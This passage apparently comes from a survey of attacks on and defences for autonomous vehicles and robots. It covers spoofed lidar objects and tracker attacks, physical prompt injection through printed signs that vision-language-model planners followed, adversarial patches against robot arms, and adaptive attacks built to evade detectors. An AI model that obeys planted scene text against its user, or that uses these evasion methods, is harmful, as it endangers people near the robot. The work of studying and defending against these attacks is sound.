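| Intensity | Looks like an ordinary fault | Noticeable, with limited effect | Far beyond ordinary faults |
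| Distance from the vehicle | Close enough to need an immediate response | Near enough to matter soon | Too far away to affect the vehicle directly |

Two yes-or-no attributes record whether the vehicle is moving and whether the error changes over time. Higher intensity doesn't always help the attacker, because a large error is easier to detect, as with the position filter described earlier.

By default an error keeps its attributes from one box to the next, so the assessor only has to work out what each module changes. A few rules keep the judgements consistent. An attack that works in fewer than 90% of frames cannot be rated high in continuity, and one that depends on uncontrollable conditions cannot be rated high in precision. The assessor can draw an arrow to braking or a collision only if the vehicle is moving and the error is close to the vehicle.

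### A false car ahead

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the graph with an attacker who uses false lidar returns to make a car brake for a vehicle that isn't there. In the most direct route, the detector reports a vehicle just ahead and the planner brakes. This is the harder route for the attacker, because a nearby object fills more of the lidar's view. A car 5 metres away returns roughly sixteen times as many points as the same car at 20 metres, and the attacker has to imitate that detail.

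A more distant false vehicle needs fewer points but gives the planner no immediate reason to brake. It can still cause braking if it appears in frame after frame and seems to move. The tracker then records it as a moving object, and the prediction module extends its path. In the simplest case,

predicted position = current position + estimated velocity × time ahead

Suppose the false vehicle seems to shift sideways by 10 centimetres per scan, at ten scans a second. The software estimates its sideways speed at 1 metre per second and predicts that it will move 3 metres in three seconds, which is most of a lane's width. The planner may then brake to avoid a collision that would never happen.

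Zhang and colleagues consider a persistent, moving false object achievable with existing techniques. This is more convincing for older lidars than for newer ones, whose random timing scatters false points by metres. The attack also requires the car's software to give the lidar more weight than the camera, whose images show no vehicle. The example describes what could happen, and no car actually braked. The nearest evidence is the simulated cooperative-perception attack described earlier, in which a slowly drifting neighbouring vehicle caused needless braking. But that attacker altered the data in a message, which allows much finer control than shining a laser at a moving car.

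### How far to rely on the graph

Two experts drew each graph separately and then resolved their disagreements. Fifteen researchers in vehicle security reviewed graphs of papers they had written or knew well, and at least 90% rated them correct or largely correct on each of six measures. Eleven of the 15 thought an expert could draw one for a familiar paper in under an hour.

The reviewers were least satisfied with how the graph represents uncertainty, which only 53% approved. The graph can show that an error could pass every step, but it doesn't include the probabilities needed to calculate how likely that is. For example, an attack with five steps and an independent 80% chance of passing each would succeed about 33% of the time. Because the graph is qualitative, its best use is to identify the step that most needs testing.

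It also assumes a stack of separate modules. Zhang and colleagues excluded end-to-end driving, in which one learned model turns sensor data directly into driving commands. Such a system does not have to produce a list of objects or a predicted path that an assessor could inspect. Xu and colleagues also excluded these systems because they considered them mainly academic and not ready for commercial use. That reason is weaker now that some robot arms work this way.

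### What sensor fusion filters out

Sensor fusion can stop an error before it reaches the planner, because a camera may still detect a pedestrian that the lidar misses. But Zhang and colleagues checked 59 attacks on object detection or localisation and found that researchers had tested only four under sensor fusion. *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reports a similar imbalance in 48 studies of attacks on perception, though the two surveys draw on much of the same literature.

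The other 55 attacks still show that someone can deceive one sensor or the model that reads it. They don't show whether a robotaxi with cameras, lidar and radar would have acted on the error, or whether fusion would have stopped it, because nobody tested this. The missing tests hardly matter for a robot that relies on a single kind of sensor, like the camera drones that followed the patterned umbrella.

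Fusion also protects less than the number of sensors suggests, because it rarely weights them equally. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, measured this in five models that combine a camera with radar. They disturbed one sensor at a time in recorded drives, either by blurring or distorting the images or by removing, adding or shifting radar points.

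The strongest camera disturbances reduced the accuracy score of the two object-detection models by about a quarter, while the strongest radar disturbances reduced it by at most 8%. The other three models estimate depth. One of them was especially fragile, and its error more than tripled under the mildest setting of one type of blur.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to how these models use radar. A camera image is dense and radar points are sparse, so the software commonly finds candidate objects in the image and keeps only the radar points that match one. This discards many false radar points, but presumably also some true ones, since an echo from a pedestrian the camera missed has no candidate to match. An assessor who reads "camera and radar" in a specification should ask whether the system can detect an object from radar alone.

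The comparison between the sensors is rough, because there is no common scale for matching a given blur with a given loss of radar points. The disturbances were also general degradation rather than patterns designed to fool a particular model.

Adding a camera to a lidar did not help much either in a simulation by Zhang, Panse and colleagues (*ATLAS*, 2026), who altered the lidar data in recorded drives and ran nine detectors on it. In the hardest test with false vehicles, the only detector that also used a camera reported them 37% of the time, compared with 32% to 37% for lidar-only detectors that likewise used one scan at a time. Other detectors that combine camera and lidar data may do better.

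### Why brief faults disappear and lasting ones do not

A tracker links detections from successive frames into a history for each object. It typically waits for several detections before it starts a track, and keeps the track for a while after the object disappears. A fault that lasts one or two frames therefore usually has no effect.

Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, found that with a common tracker set-up, an attack had to fool the detector in at least 60 consecutive frames to erase an object such as a stop sign. Even a 98% success rate per frame was not enough. If each frame were independent, the chance of fooling 60 in a row would be

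0.98⁶⁰ ≈ 0.30

At the 84.8% rate of the altered stop sign described earlier, the chance would be about one in 20,000.

Successive frames are not independent, however. They show nearly the same view, so a pattern that causes an error in one will often cause an error in the next, and long runs of errors are more likely than this arithmetic gives. *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (Motro and Ghosh, 2019) points out that trackers are typically designed for detector errors that occur randomly over time, and modifies a tracker to allow for persistent ones. Without such a modification, a tracker is likely to treat a lasting error as a real change in the scene.

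Tracking can also help the attacker. Once a false object has a track, the tracker fills in the frames where the attack fails, so the graph raises the error's continuity from medium to high. Jia and colleagues also showed that an attack designed against the tracker had to fool the system in only two or three frames on average. Although the 60-frame requirement hinders attackers who ignore tracking, it is therefore a poor measure of safety against those who plan for it.

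Some detectors combine several scans before tracking begins. In the ATLAS simulation, these detectors were better at finding hidden vehicles but worse at rejecting false ones, which they reported in 45% to 54% of cases in the hardest test. They also depended heavily on the newest scan. One detector that used four scans missed its target about 47% of the time when only the newest scan was corrupted, but only about 15% of the time when the other three were corrupted instead.

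Zhang, Panse and colleagues suspect that a common training method explains why detectors are vulnerable to false vehicles. Developers often paste recorded vehicles into other scans to give a detector more examples, and an injected vehicle closely resembles a pasted one.

### When a wrong prediction changes the driving

Prediction can enlarge a sensing error only if the software uses the prediction. Researchers have shown that a learned predictor in Baidu's Apollo is vulnerable, but Apollo uses it only when the other vehicle is close and the road has no clear lane markings. Otherwise, the lane largely determines the prediction. Apollo also smooths each object's path before making a prediction, and may make none for an object that is barely moving.

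Details of the vehicle's software can decide whether a published attack would work. In one physical demonstration, researchers placed objects around a parked car, and the victim vehicle's software predicted that the car would move and braked hard. Zhang and colleagues note that Apollo would not have made any prediction for a stationary car. Researchers often test attacks on a detector, a tracker and a predictor that they chose and connected themselves, rather than on a complete vehicle, and this leaves out such safeguards. Duration also matters, as one team found it much harder to sustain a false prediction for six frames than to cause one in a single frame.

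Even an error that reaches the planner may not change what the robot does. A false obstacle directly ahead calls for braking on almost any road, but other errors matter only in certain scenes. If the software is slow to detect the car in front, little happens while both cars travel at the same speed, but a collision may follow if the car in front has stopped. Most demonstrations with altered signs use stop signs, where the danger is obvious, and researchers have explored other signs less. A success rate measured in one scene is therefore a poor guide to success in others, and an assessor should ask how often the robot meets the scene in which the attack worked.

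Errors can also travel backwards through the modules. The software uses the robot's estimated position to place other vehicles on its map, so an error in that estimate can misplace all of them. Xu and colleagues describe a case in which false motion readings trigger a camera's stabiliser when nothing needs correcting. This blurs the image, and the perception model mislabels what is in it.

### Stopping a robot that sees correctly

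A planner can also make a needless stop when every sensor reading is accurate. *Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2022) searched for such cases in two versions of Apollo and one of Autoware. The testing tool added ordinary objects to simulated scenes where normal driving rules gave a car no reason to stop. It checked whether the planner stopped anyway, or gave up a necessary manoeuvre such as a lane change. The planner received the exact size and position of every object, so faulty perception could not be the cause.

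They found nine flaws, seven of which could stop a car permanently. Only one looked like a programming mistake. The other eight came from deliberately cautious rules. One such rule keeps a fixed clearance from objects beside the road, which can reduce the space the planner considers usable:

usable width = lane width − clearance extending in from the left − clearance extending in from the right

If the calculated width is less than the width of the car, the software treats the lane as blocked even when it is empty. Another rule makes Apollo wait at a four-way stop for any vehicle that arrived first. Apollo could mistake parked bicycles for waiting vehicles and never proceed because the bicycles didn't move.

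The evidence for these stops is good but limited. In a simulation with the complete Autoware software, the car had not moved after about 30 minutes, and the researchers confirmed from the code that it never would. They also ran Autoware on data recorded while manually driving a real car past roadside objects, and the software output a decision to stop in every frame. They had no access to the planning software of commercial robotaxis, which may have different rules.

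Correcting a cautious rule is harder than correcting a bug, because a smaller clearance would keep the car moving but might let it hit something. Wan and colleagues suggest a clearance that shrinks as the car slows down, since a slow car needs less room. They left the design to future work because it would also have to account for the vehicle's size and road conditions.

The same trade-off affects defences against false readings. Many of these defences slow or stop the robot when its inputs disagree. A sudden stop can cause a rear-end collision. A stationary car can force other drivers into the oncoming lane or, outside a fire station, delay an emergency crew. An attacker who only wants to disrupt a service may just need to trigger such a stop.

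Wan and colleagues cite a video of a Waymo robotaxi that got stuck near traffic cones that were not blocking its way. The car called remote operators twice, which made matters worse, and a roadside crew eventually had to come. The trip took over ten minutes longer than it should have. The cause is not public, though the car's display showed its surroundings correctly. An operator therefore needs a tested way to get a stopped robot moving again, including when remote help fails.

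## Robots steered by vision-language models

Some newer robots do what a sign says, whoever put it there. These robots use vision-language models, which take in pictures and text and answer in text, or related models that turn the same inputs into movement. An attacker can exploit them with a sign they read correctly, whereas a sticker on a stop sign works by making a model misread the sign.

### What replaces the separate modules

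A vision-language model can serve as a robot's planner. It receives camera images and a task, such as choosing a rooftop for a drone's emergency landing, and writes out a decision that conventional software carries out. Another program can check the decision against a map or a distance sensor before the drone moves. But the model perceives, predicts and plans in one step. If it chooses a roof with people on it, an investigator cannot look up whether it failed to detect them or detected them and chose that roof anyway, unless its written reasons mention them.

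A vision-language-action model leaves even less to inspect. At each step it computes

movement = f(camera images, written instruction, joint positions)

where f is one large learned model whose output goes to the motors. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *One Patch, Many Policies*, studied a closely related model that outputs 32 movements at a time, each made up of seven numbers for the position, rotation and grip of the robot's hand. An inspector could read all 224 numbers without learning whether the model had mistaken a cup for a bowl.

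Developers often start from a public base model and train it further on their own robot and tasks. Wang, Xu and Li (2026), in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, warn that an attacker can prepare a patch on the public model and use it against private versions. In their simulations, patches developed on one set of tasks also worked on three others. OpenVLA, a public model, normally completed 53% to 78% of the tasks in each set, but at most 10% under attack. Another public model, π0, was less affected, and two of the three patches had little or no effect on it in some sets. Models built from the same base are therefore likely, but not certain, to share a weakness.

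### Signs that the model follows

A vision-language model can read a sentence written on a piece of cardboard, while a conventional sign classifier can only choose from a fixed list of road signs. In *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025), researchers placed misleading signs in view of four systems. The first chose a rooftop for a drone's emergency landing, the second drove a car, the third searched for a particular police car from the air, and the fourth was a small robotic vehicle with another vehicle blocking its way.

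The researchers ran each system on two general-purpose models, GPT-4o and the smaller InternVL2.5. The table shows how often the model gave the answer the attacker wanted, on images the researchers had not used to design the signs.

| System | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drone landing | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| Driving | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |
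| Aerial tracking | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |
| Real vehicle, sign on the obstacle | 4% | 88% | 17% | 54% |
| Real vehicle, sign to the side | 4% | 93% | 17% | 42% |

InternVL gave the attacker's answer in 51% of the driving images with a sign, but it also did so in a third of them without one, so the sign added only 18 percentage points. GPT-4o made far fewer mistakes without a sign but followed the signs more often, which Burbano and colleagues attribute to its better ability to read text.

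In the vehicle test, GPT-4o identified the obstacle and the risk of a collision, but instructed the vehicle to move forward because the sign suggested that this was safe. Better object detection would therefore not have prevented the error.

The percentages for the real vehicle are based on commands the model issued for camera images, not on collisions. The landing test also ran as a closed loop in a simulator. There, the drone always chose the safe roof when there was no sign, but landed on the hazardous one in 92% of runs with a sign. The attackers knew the system's task and standing instructions and could query the model while preparing the signs. Signs made without this preparation sometimes failed. Both models date from 2024, so the figures are weak evidence of how often a current model would follow a sign.

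Ordinary notes can work too, though less often. In *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) photographed a table where a robot arm was supposed to sort fruit and vegetables into baskets. Each photo showed one of 20 misleading printed notes or a harmless one. Over 5,670 trials, the misleading notes succeeded 27.0% of the time with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B. The models only wrote plans, and no arm moved. Each test was run ten times with the model's randomness set to its minimum, so the number of independent tests is much smaller than 5,670.

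The models almost always mentioned a note in their written reasons when they followed it, but they also often mentioned a note and dismissed it. A developer can therefore measure how often a model notices text in the scene separately from how often it follows that text.

### Why a robot cannot ignore every sign

One defense is to make the robot ignore written instructions in its surroundings, or accept them only from authenticated people. Burbano and colleagues think authentication could work in a household, where the robot knows everyone who may give it orders. Authentication fails on a public street, where a self-driving car may have to obey a sign held by a road worker it has never encountered.

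In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) call this problem *trust boundary confusion*. In conventional software, a trust boundary separates the user's commands, which the program carries out, from outside data, which it only processes. Road signs are outside data, yet a robot sometimes has to put them above its user's command. A car told to drive ahead must stop at a road-closed sign but ignore an advertisement that tells it to turn. In edited street scenes, the unprotected system drove past the road-closed sign and turned for the advertisement.

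A list of forbidden phrases would not solve this, because the same instruction can be correct or dangerous depending on the robot's surroundings. For example, "turn right" could steer a robot around a roadblock or off a cliff.

Chang and colleagues compared seven models, counting how often each followed misleading text and how often it ignored helpful text. In one comparison, GPT-5 without a defence followed none of the misleading text but acted on only 3.7% of the helpful text. A filter that removed all embedded instructions blocked every misleading instruction and every helpful one. Both would get a perfect score on a security test that counted only successful attacks.

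Samarakoon and colleagues tried three simpler defences: telling the model to ignore text in the scene, having it check its plan in a separate query, and masking the text. All three made the attacks substantially less effective, but they may cause problems when a robot has to read labels. They suit a sorting arm with fixed rules better than a car.

Chang and colleagues' own defence uses three queries. The model first lists all the text and symbols in view, then judges whether they state a legitimate constraint, given the user's instruction and a set of safety rules. Finally, it plans, following either the sign or the user. With this defence, GPT-5 still followed no misleading text and acted on 97% of the helpful text. The weakest model, DeepSeek-VL, acted on only 38%.

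Many of these measurements come from photo-editing software, where the helpful text was a copyright notice or a request not to alter the image. The evidence from physical robots consists of individual demonstrations, such as one in which a robot arm followed a wet-paint warning it had previously ignored.

The design runs three queries in a row, which may take too long for a moving car. If the model judges a sign to be legitimate, it follows the sign instead of the user's instruction, so one wrong judgement gives the attacker control. Chang and colleagues also warn that text copied from the scene into the second query can act as an injected instruction, a problem that software agents have too.

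A robot can't tell a forged road-closed sign from a real one by its wording alone, but the surroundings sometimes help. In a repeat of the rooftop test, the defended system rejected the sign because people were visible on the roof. Where nothing in view contradicts the sign, a cautious designer could let text make the robot slow down or stop, but require another sensor to confirm that it should proceed before it acts on text telling it to do so. Neither team tested such a rule, and it would still allow the needless stops described earlier.

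### Patches that make an arm fail

Adversarial patches, which contain no readable instruction, also work on vision-language-action models. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a printed patch on a real arm running OpenVLA, with 50 trials per condition. The patch reduced the arm's success rate from 72% to 12% at putting a bottle into a pot, and from 58% to 8% at moving a toy tiger from one bowl to another.

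These differences are too large to be due to chance. For the bottle task, the true success rate is probably between 58% and 83% without the patch and between 6% and 24% with it. The attackers needed to observe only the opening frames of a task, but they also used information from inside the model, so the result does not apply to models whose workings are secret. In simulation, compressing the camera images lowered the average attack success rate only slightly, from 81.0% to 79.2%, and blurring them lowered it to 80.2%.

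The study reports no physical trials with an ordinary picture in place of the patch, so it does not show how much of the patch's physical effect came from the computed pattern. Liu and colleagues did make such a comparison in simulation. The model they used to develop the patch completed 95.5% of tasks normally, 62.3% with a random pattern in view and 35.3% with the computed one, so more than half of the drop did not depend on the computed pattern. They also tested a second model, whose internals they had not used to design the patch. The random pattern lowered its success only from 99% to 92%, while the computed patch lowered it to 42%, so most of that drop was due to the computed pattern.

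In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared two model designs, π0 and RDT, using a small ball with a computed surface texture. Both designs produce a movement by refining random numbers in several passes. The researchers had access only to the models' outputs.

| Model and setting | Success without the ball | Success with the ball |
| --- | --- | --- |
| π0, simulated tidy table | 75.1% | 36.4% |
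| π0, simulated clutter and changing light | 35.4% | 1.9% |
| π0, real two-armed robot | 60.2% | 28.4% |
| RDT, simulated tidy table | 57.1% | 25.7% |
| RDT, simulated clutter and changing light | 33.5% | 2.1% |
| RDT, real two-armed robot | 43.2% | 17.6% |

Both models' success rates fell to near zero in clutter, where they already failed about two thirds of the time without the ball. The ball lowered success rates by 31 to 39 percentage points in all the simulated settings. Refining the movement in several passes did not protect either model. When only one of the robot's three cameras could see the ball, the drop shrank to between 14 and 19 points, so extra viewpoints help if an object cannot appear in all of them. The comparison runs had no ball at all, so again the effect of a plain ball is unknown.

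In all these tests, the arm mostly just failed at its task. Making it perform a different task is harder. *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (2026) describes a test of a printed patch on an arm told to pick up a toy bee. The arm picked up a watch instead in 8 of 15 trials, compared with 4 of 15 for an older method. With so few trials, the true rate for the newer patch could be from about 30% to 75%. When the researchers tried such patches on variants of another model, at most 12% succeeded. So far, patches that disrupt an arm have carried over to other models much better than patches that redirect it.

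### Comparing the camera with the joints

Retraining can make these models harder to disrupt. In *VLAGuard*, Yin and Zhang (2026) retrained the vision part of the model to keep its attention on the gripper and the target object. In 2,000 trials on a real arm, this raised the average success rate under patch attacks from 23.0% to 67.4% without adding computation during operation. *CertVLA* (2026) offers a mathematical guarantee against certain visual attacks, but Wang, Xu and Li point out that it must run the model several times for each decision.

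Wang, Xu and Li developed a check for these patches that needs no retraining. They noticed that patches which work across many tasks tend to distort how the model perceives the robot itself. Some look to the model like a second arm, and others suppress the features of the real one. A patch cannot alter the joint sensors' readings, so the software can compare those readings with the model's perception of the robot.

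The software first calculates where the arm should appear in the camera image, using the joint angles from the sensors, the manufacturer's data on the shape of each part, and the camera's known position and optics. It then divides the image into a grid and marks the cells that the wrist, palm and gripper should cover.

It then estimates where the model perceives an arm. The vision part of the model turns each cell into a set of numbers, called features. From ordinary images, the researchers recorded what these features typically look like for the robot and for the background. The software gives each cell in a new image a weight, which is larger the more its features resemble the robot and not the background. The weights add up to 1, and the mismatch is

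discrepancy = √(sum over all cells of weight × distance²)

where distance runs from a cell to the nearest cell that the arm should cover. If all the weight falls on the expected cells, the discrepancy is zero. If a patch ten cells away attracts a tenth of the weight, it is √(0.1 × 10²), or about 3.2 cells.

The software reports an attack when the mismatch exceeds a set threshold. It then hides the image cells that contribute most to the mismatch from the model, one at a time, choosing only cells outside the arm's expected position. It stops when the mismatch falls below the threshold or it reaches a limit. The arm continues its task using the rest of the image.

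The researchers tested the attack and the defence on a real robot arm that had to put a toy duck into a bowl. The arm succeeded in 19 of 20 trials without a patch and in 5 of 20 with one. With the defence on, the software detected the attack in all 20 trials and the arm completed the task in 16. Detection was more reliable than recovery, so stopping after an alarm may be safer than carrying on when a failed movement could hurt someone.

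The researchers set the threshold without any examples of attacks. In simulation, the detector caught an average of 97.8% of attacked images on OpenVLA and 93.8% on π0, with false alarms on 1.7% and 0.9% of clean images. At the higher rate, a task lasting 200 images would still produce about three false alarms. These did little harm because the response only hides a few cells, whereas stopping the robot at every alarm would be much more disruptive. Success on clean tasks changed by no more than three percentage points.

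The check's advantage over other detectors was largest against an attack that inserted a picture of another robot arm. On OpenVLA, it scored a randomly chosen attacked image above a clean one 97% of the time, slightly less often than for the patches. Of five detectors that rely on the image alone, the best did so 78% of the time and the other four between 50% and 53%, about the same as guessing, probably because a picture of an arm doesn't look suspicious. A real second arm working alongside the robot might also trigger the check.

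Wang, Xu and Li also ran two adaptive attacks. One optimised the patch to disturb the model while leaving the robot's features intact. The other assumed full knowledge of the detector and optimised the patch to keep the discrepancy low. In both, patches that still disrupted the arm also disturbed the robot's features or set off the detector, and patches that avoided this did little more harm than random noise. The defence did better than the drone-tracking defence PercepGuard, whose detection rate collapsed once attackers took it into account. But both tests modified the same existing attack, on one model and one set of simulated tasks, and neither used the real arm.

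The method also depends on trustworthy joint sensors. An attacker who can falsify their readings, for example from inside the robot's own network, could move the expected position to match the false one. The camera must not move after calibration. In simulation, turning it by five degrees produced a mismatch that the check could usually distinguish from normal operation. That makes the check useful for noticing a knocked camera, but the operator then has to find out whether a patch or a loose bracket caused the alarm. The arm must also be in the picture, which rules out most drones and cars.

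Wang, Xu and Li acknowledge that a patch could change how the model perceives an object without affecting how it perceives the arm. The patch that swapped the toy bee for the watch may do this, but they did not test it. The check would also miss a misleading sign, since a model can locate the arm correctly while following the sign's instructions.

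## Choosing defences: sturdier models, cross-checks and limits on action

The check that compares a robot arm's camera images with its joint readings works only for a robot that can see its own arm. Other defences suit almost any robot. A designer can make the model harder to fool, compare its output with other evidence, and limit what the robot may do if both of those fail. Designers tend to encounter these defences in that order because it is the order that data passes through the software.

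### Training a model on attacks

In adversarial training, developers add deliberately altered images to the training data, each with its correct label. An attacker looks for the change δ that maximises the model's error, as described earlier. The developer runs the same search during training and adjusts the model's internal settings, θ, to

minimise the average over training images of [max error(f_θ(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε]

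The model then learns to do as well as it can on the worst changes the search finds. A search of ten steps per image makes training take roughly eleven times as long, but the finished model runs at its usual speed.

Adversarial training can't guarantee that a model will resist attack, because the search may miss a worse change and ε limits only one kind of change. Yu, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *PhySense* that such defences usually suit particular attacks. An earlier team found that the usual methods failed against physical attacks and instead trained its models on images with rectangles covered up. Adversarial training also often lowers accuracy on ordinary images, and can do so more for some kinds of object than for others. A developer who retrains a robotaxi to resist altered signs should check that it hasn't become worse at detecting cyclists.

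Retraining can still help a great deal. It nearly tripled the success rate of Yin and Zhang's robot arm under patch attacks, but the arm failed at a third of its tasks. Its owner would therefore need something to catch the failures.

Some developers clean each image before the model sees it, rather than changing the model. Yu and colleagues tested two such methods on patterns that made a detector mislabel vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. The methods restored the right label in only 11.4% and 25.3% of cases. The second, DiffPure, which redraws the whole image, changed the label on 98.2% of attacked images, but usually to another wrong one. A mismatch in image size between DiffPure and the car's detector caused part of the problem, so a version built for that detector might do better.

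### A guarantee for one size of patch

A certified patch defence comes with a proof that no patch up to a stated size can change the model's answer on a given image. One common method uses voting. For an image 200 pixels wide, the software runs the model 200 times, each time on a strip 20 pixels wide that starts one pixel further along and wraps round at the edge. It then picks the label that comes up most often.

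A patch 30 pixels wide can touch at most 30 + 20 − 1 = 49 of those 20-pixel strips. At worst, all 49 votes switch from the winner to the runner-up, which shrinks the winner's lead by 98. If "stop sign" wins by 160 votes to 40, its lead is 120, so no pattern on that patch can overturn it. Unlike a measured detection rate, the proof covers attackers who know exactly how the defence works.

By the same arithmetic, a patch 45 pixels wide touches up to 64 strips and could shift the lead by 128, so the guarantee no longer applies, although the model may still answer correctly. The guarantee also does not cover light projected across the whole sign, or several patches at once unless the developer allowed for them. A patch grows larger in the image as the car approaches, so the guarantee may hold at 40 metres but not at 20.

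Buyers should therefore ask for both ordinary and certified accuracy. Ordinary accuracy is the share of test images the model labels correctly. Certified accuracy is the share it labels correctly with a proof that no patch up to a stated size can change the label. It is never higher than ordinary accuracy, and buyers need the patch size to interpret it.

The repeated runs also take time. In *Detecting Perception-based Attacks using Visual Odometry*, Xu, Deng and Zhang measured a delay of 119 milliseconds for DetectorGuard, a certified defence against patches that hide objects. A car at 60 km/h covers about two metres in that time. DetectorGuard caught 74% of their hiding attacks in clear conditions. This result is weak evidence for or against its guarantee, because the researchers simulated the attacks by altering data inside the driving software instead of placing patches in the scene.

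### Checking a label against how the object behaves

Because the model will sometimes be wrong, a consistency check looks for evidence that contradicts its output. Zhang and colleagues explain that this often works because most attacks cannot control an error precisely or sustain it in every frame, so the false output soon conflicts with other evidence. They expect such checks to work best outdoors, where there is plenty of evidence to compare.

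PhySense, the system that Yu's team built, judges what an object is from four kinds of evidence. It estimates the object's size in three dimensions, samples its surface texture, follows how it moves, and looks at how it interacts with things nearby, such as a car following another car. For each possible set of labels, it computes

score = size and texture evidence + weighted behaviour evidence + weighted interaction evidence

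and picks the set that scores highest for the whole scene. If its label for an object differs from the perception model's, it reports an attack and offers its own label as a correction. A patch on the back of a car may change the perception model's label to "pedestrian", but the object is still four metres long and still changes lanes.

The team tested PhySense on short clips of single objects from two sets of recorded drives and one simulator. These are the results for the larger patches.

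| Data | Attacks detected | Label corrected | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| nuScenes, recorded drives | 99.7% | 98.3% | 5.1% |
| KITTI, recorded drives | 100% | 99.99% | 0% |
| Carla, simulator | 99.9% | 98.9% | 5.1% |

The detection rates are excellent but hard to reconcile with another figure in the paper. On nuScenes, PhySense reportedly missed or mislabelled over 5% of the objects that the perception model got wrong, while the correction rate implies less than 2%. Many of the errors confused cars with trucks, which would seldom change how a robotaxi drives.

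The check took 37 milliseconds on average on a powerful desktop computer. Removing any one kind of evidence made it perform worse, and without size it corrected only 70% of labels. Yu and colleagues also drove a Tesla Model 3 for 8.6 hours in tests with printed, displayed and projected patterns. Accuracy fell slightly, mostly because passing objects blocked the view. The displayed and projected patterns often failed by themselves in daylight, so the team tested them in the dark.

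When the researchers redesigned the patterns with knowledge of the defence, 12.0% of those from their best strategy got past it at least once. That is a good result, but partly because the search for such patterns was slow. Yu and colleagues accept that an attacker with enough computing time could do better. PhySense also relies on its sensor readings being accurate, so false readings could corrupt the evidence it uses.

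Results for PercepGuard, the movement check that the redesigned umbrella pattern defeated, show how much such figures depend on the tester. Its developers reported 99% detection with 5% false alarms, even against adaptive attacks, in *That Person Moves Like a Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023). Yu's team measured 95.9% detection with 23.3% false alarms on its own data. These two teams and the umbrella's designers all used different attacks and scenes, and those a buyer's robot encounters will differ again.

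### Checking over time and between sensors

Xu, Deng and Zhang's own detector uses less computing power because it doesn't need a learned model for the comparison. It extends *PhyScout* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2024), a check for self-driving cars, to other robots. The software picks out distinctive points in each camera image, such as corners and edges. From the robot's estimated movement, it predicts where those points should appear in the next image, then computes

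mismatch = average distance between predicted and observed points

If the robot's software misjudges how the robot moved, the points appear in the wrong places. In one simulated attack, the mismatch rose to 132, above the alarm threshold of 40. The method can also reveal a hidden obstacle. If a car disappears from the list of detected objects but the points on it are still where they should be, the car is probably still there.

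The detector caught 99.5% of simulated attacks within a tenth of a second in clear conditions, but it caught none in fog, and DetectorGuard and PercepGuard did no better. The detector also raised false alarms on motorways, where fewer points stay in view long enough to match, but the paper gives no rate. Fog also makes lidar and cameras less reliable, so the robot should be more cautious in fog even if no alarm sounds.

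Processing sensor data can remove evidence that a check needs. *ADoPT* (2023) describes a lidar check that compares raw points from scan to scan, because a perception model can lose small objects such as pedestrians and cyclists.

Slow attacks call for a check with a memory. A standard method adds up the errors that exceed a small allowance:

new total = max(0, old total + size of error − allowance)

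If the position is off by 1.2 metres at every check, a rule that rejects single errors above 3 metres never triggers. With an allowance of 1 metre, the running total grows by 0.2 at each check, so it passes a threshold of 5 after about 25 checks, or 2.5 seconds at ten checks a second. An attacker who stays under the allowance can still avoid detection, but can push the robot off course only slowly. As with satellite spoofing, the prediction must come from a source that the false readings have not already influenced.

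Comparing two sensors is a stronger defence than comparing one sensor with its own past readings, provided the same attacker cannot deceive both. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) states this assumption for cars that check radio messages against their own sensors, and recommends sensors with independent weaknesses. In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan (2026) tested what happens when the assumption fails, by altering camera and lidar data so that both showed the same false object in 400 recorded scenes. A model that combines the two sensors accepted the object 85.5% of the time. Khan edited the data directly, and producing the same agreement on a moving car would be much harder.

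### What a false alarm rate means for a fleet

A detector that runs ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. With one false alarm per 100,000 checks, which sounds negligible, the rate per vehicle is

36,000 / 100,000 = 0.36 false alarms an hour

or about one every three hours. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles on the road would produce 360 an hour, one every ten seconds. If each vehicle met a real attack once in 10,000 hours, its operators would see 3,600 false alarms for every genuine one. They would soon stop taking them seriously.

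PhySense's 5% false-alarm rate applies to whole clips of an object, not to each check, but a car that passes 200 objects in an hour would still get about ten false alarms. Requiring three alarms in a row helps less than it would if the checks were independent, because whatever caused the first false alarm, such as rain on the lens, is usually still there a tenth of a second later. With independent checks, a 5% rate would fall to about one in 8,000.

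Raising the detection threshold reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through. In a GPS World article on detecting spoofing in cities, each threshold was the largest value the test measure reached in recordings without spoofing. Deep city streets needed their own threshold because buildings block and reflect the signals, which raises the measure even when there is no attack. The thresholds therefore gave no false alarms on those recordings, but they could still give false alarms on other streets.

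A short trial cannot show that a detector's false-alarm rate is low enough. If a detector raises no false alarms in n independent checks, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. Even if there were no false alarms in the 8.6 hours of the Tesla tests, that would show only that the rate was below about 0.35 an hour, the rate that overwhelmed the imaginary fleet. Showing that a vehicle has less than one false alarm per 1,000 hours takes about 3,000 hours of driving without any.

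A robot's response to an alarm should therefore be no more disruptive than the alarm's reliability justifies. If an alarm goes off often, the robot can safely respond by giving one sensor less weight or leaving more distance to the car ahead. An emergency stop needs much better evidence, or a second alarm from a different kind of check.

### Keeping a drone inside a boundary

Runtime assurance is designed on the assumption that the complex software will fail at some point. A simple monitor checks what the robot is about to do and switches control to a simple backup controller if the robot gets too close to a limit. Bulusu lists one such design, Simplex, among the established defences for machines of this kind.

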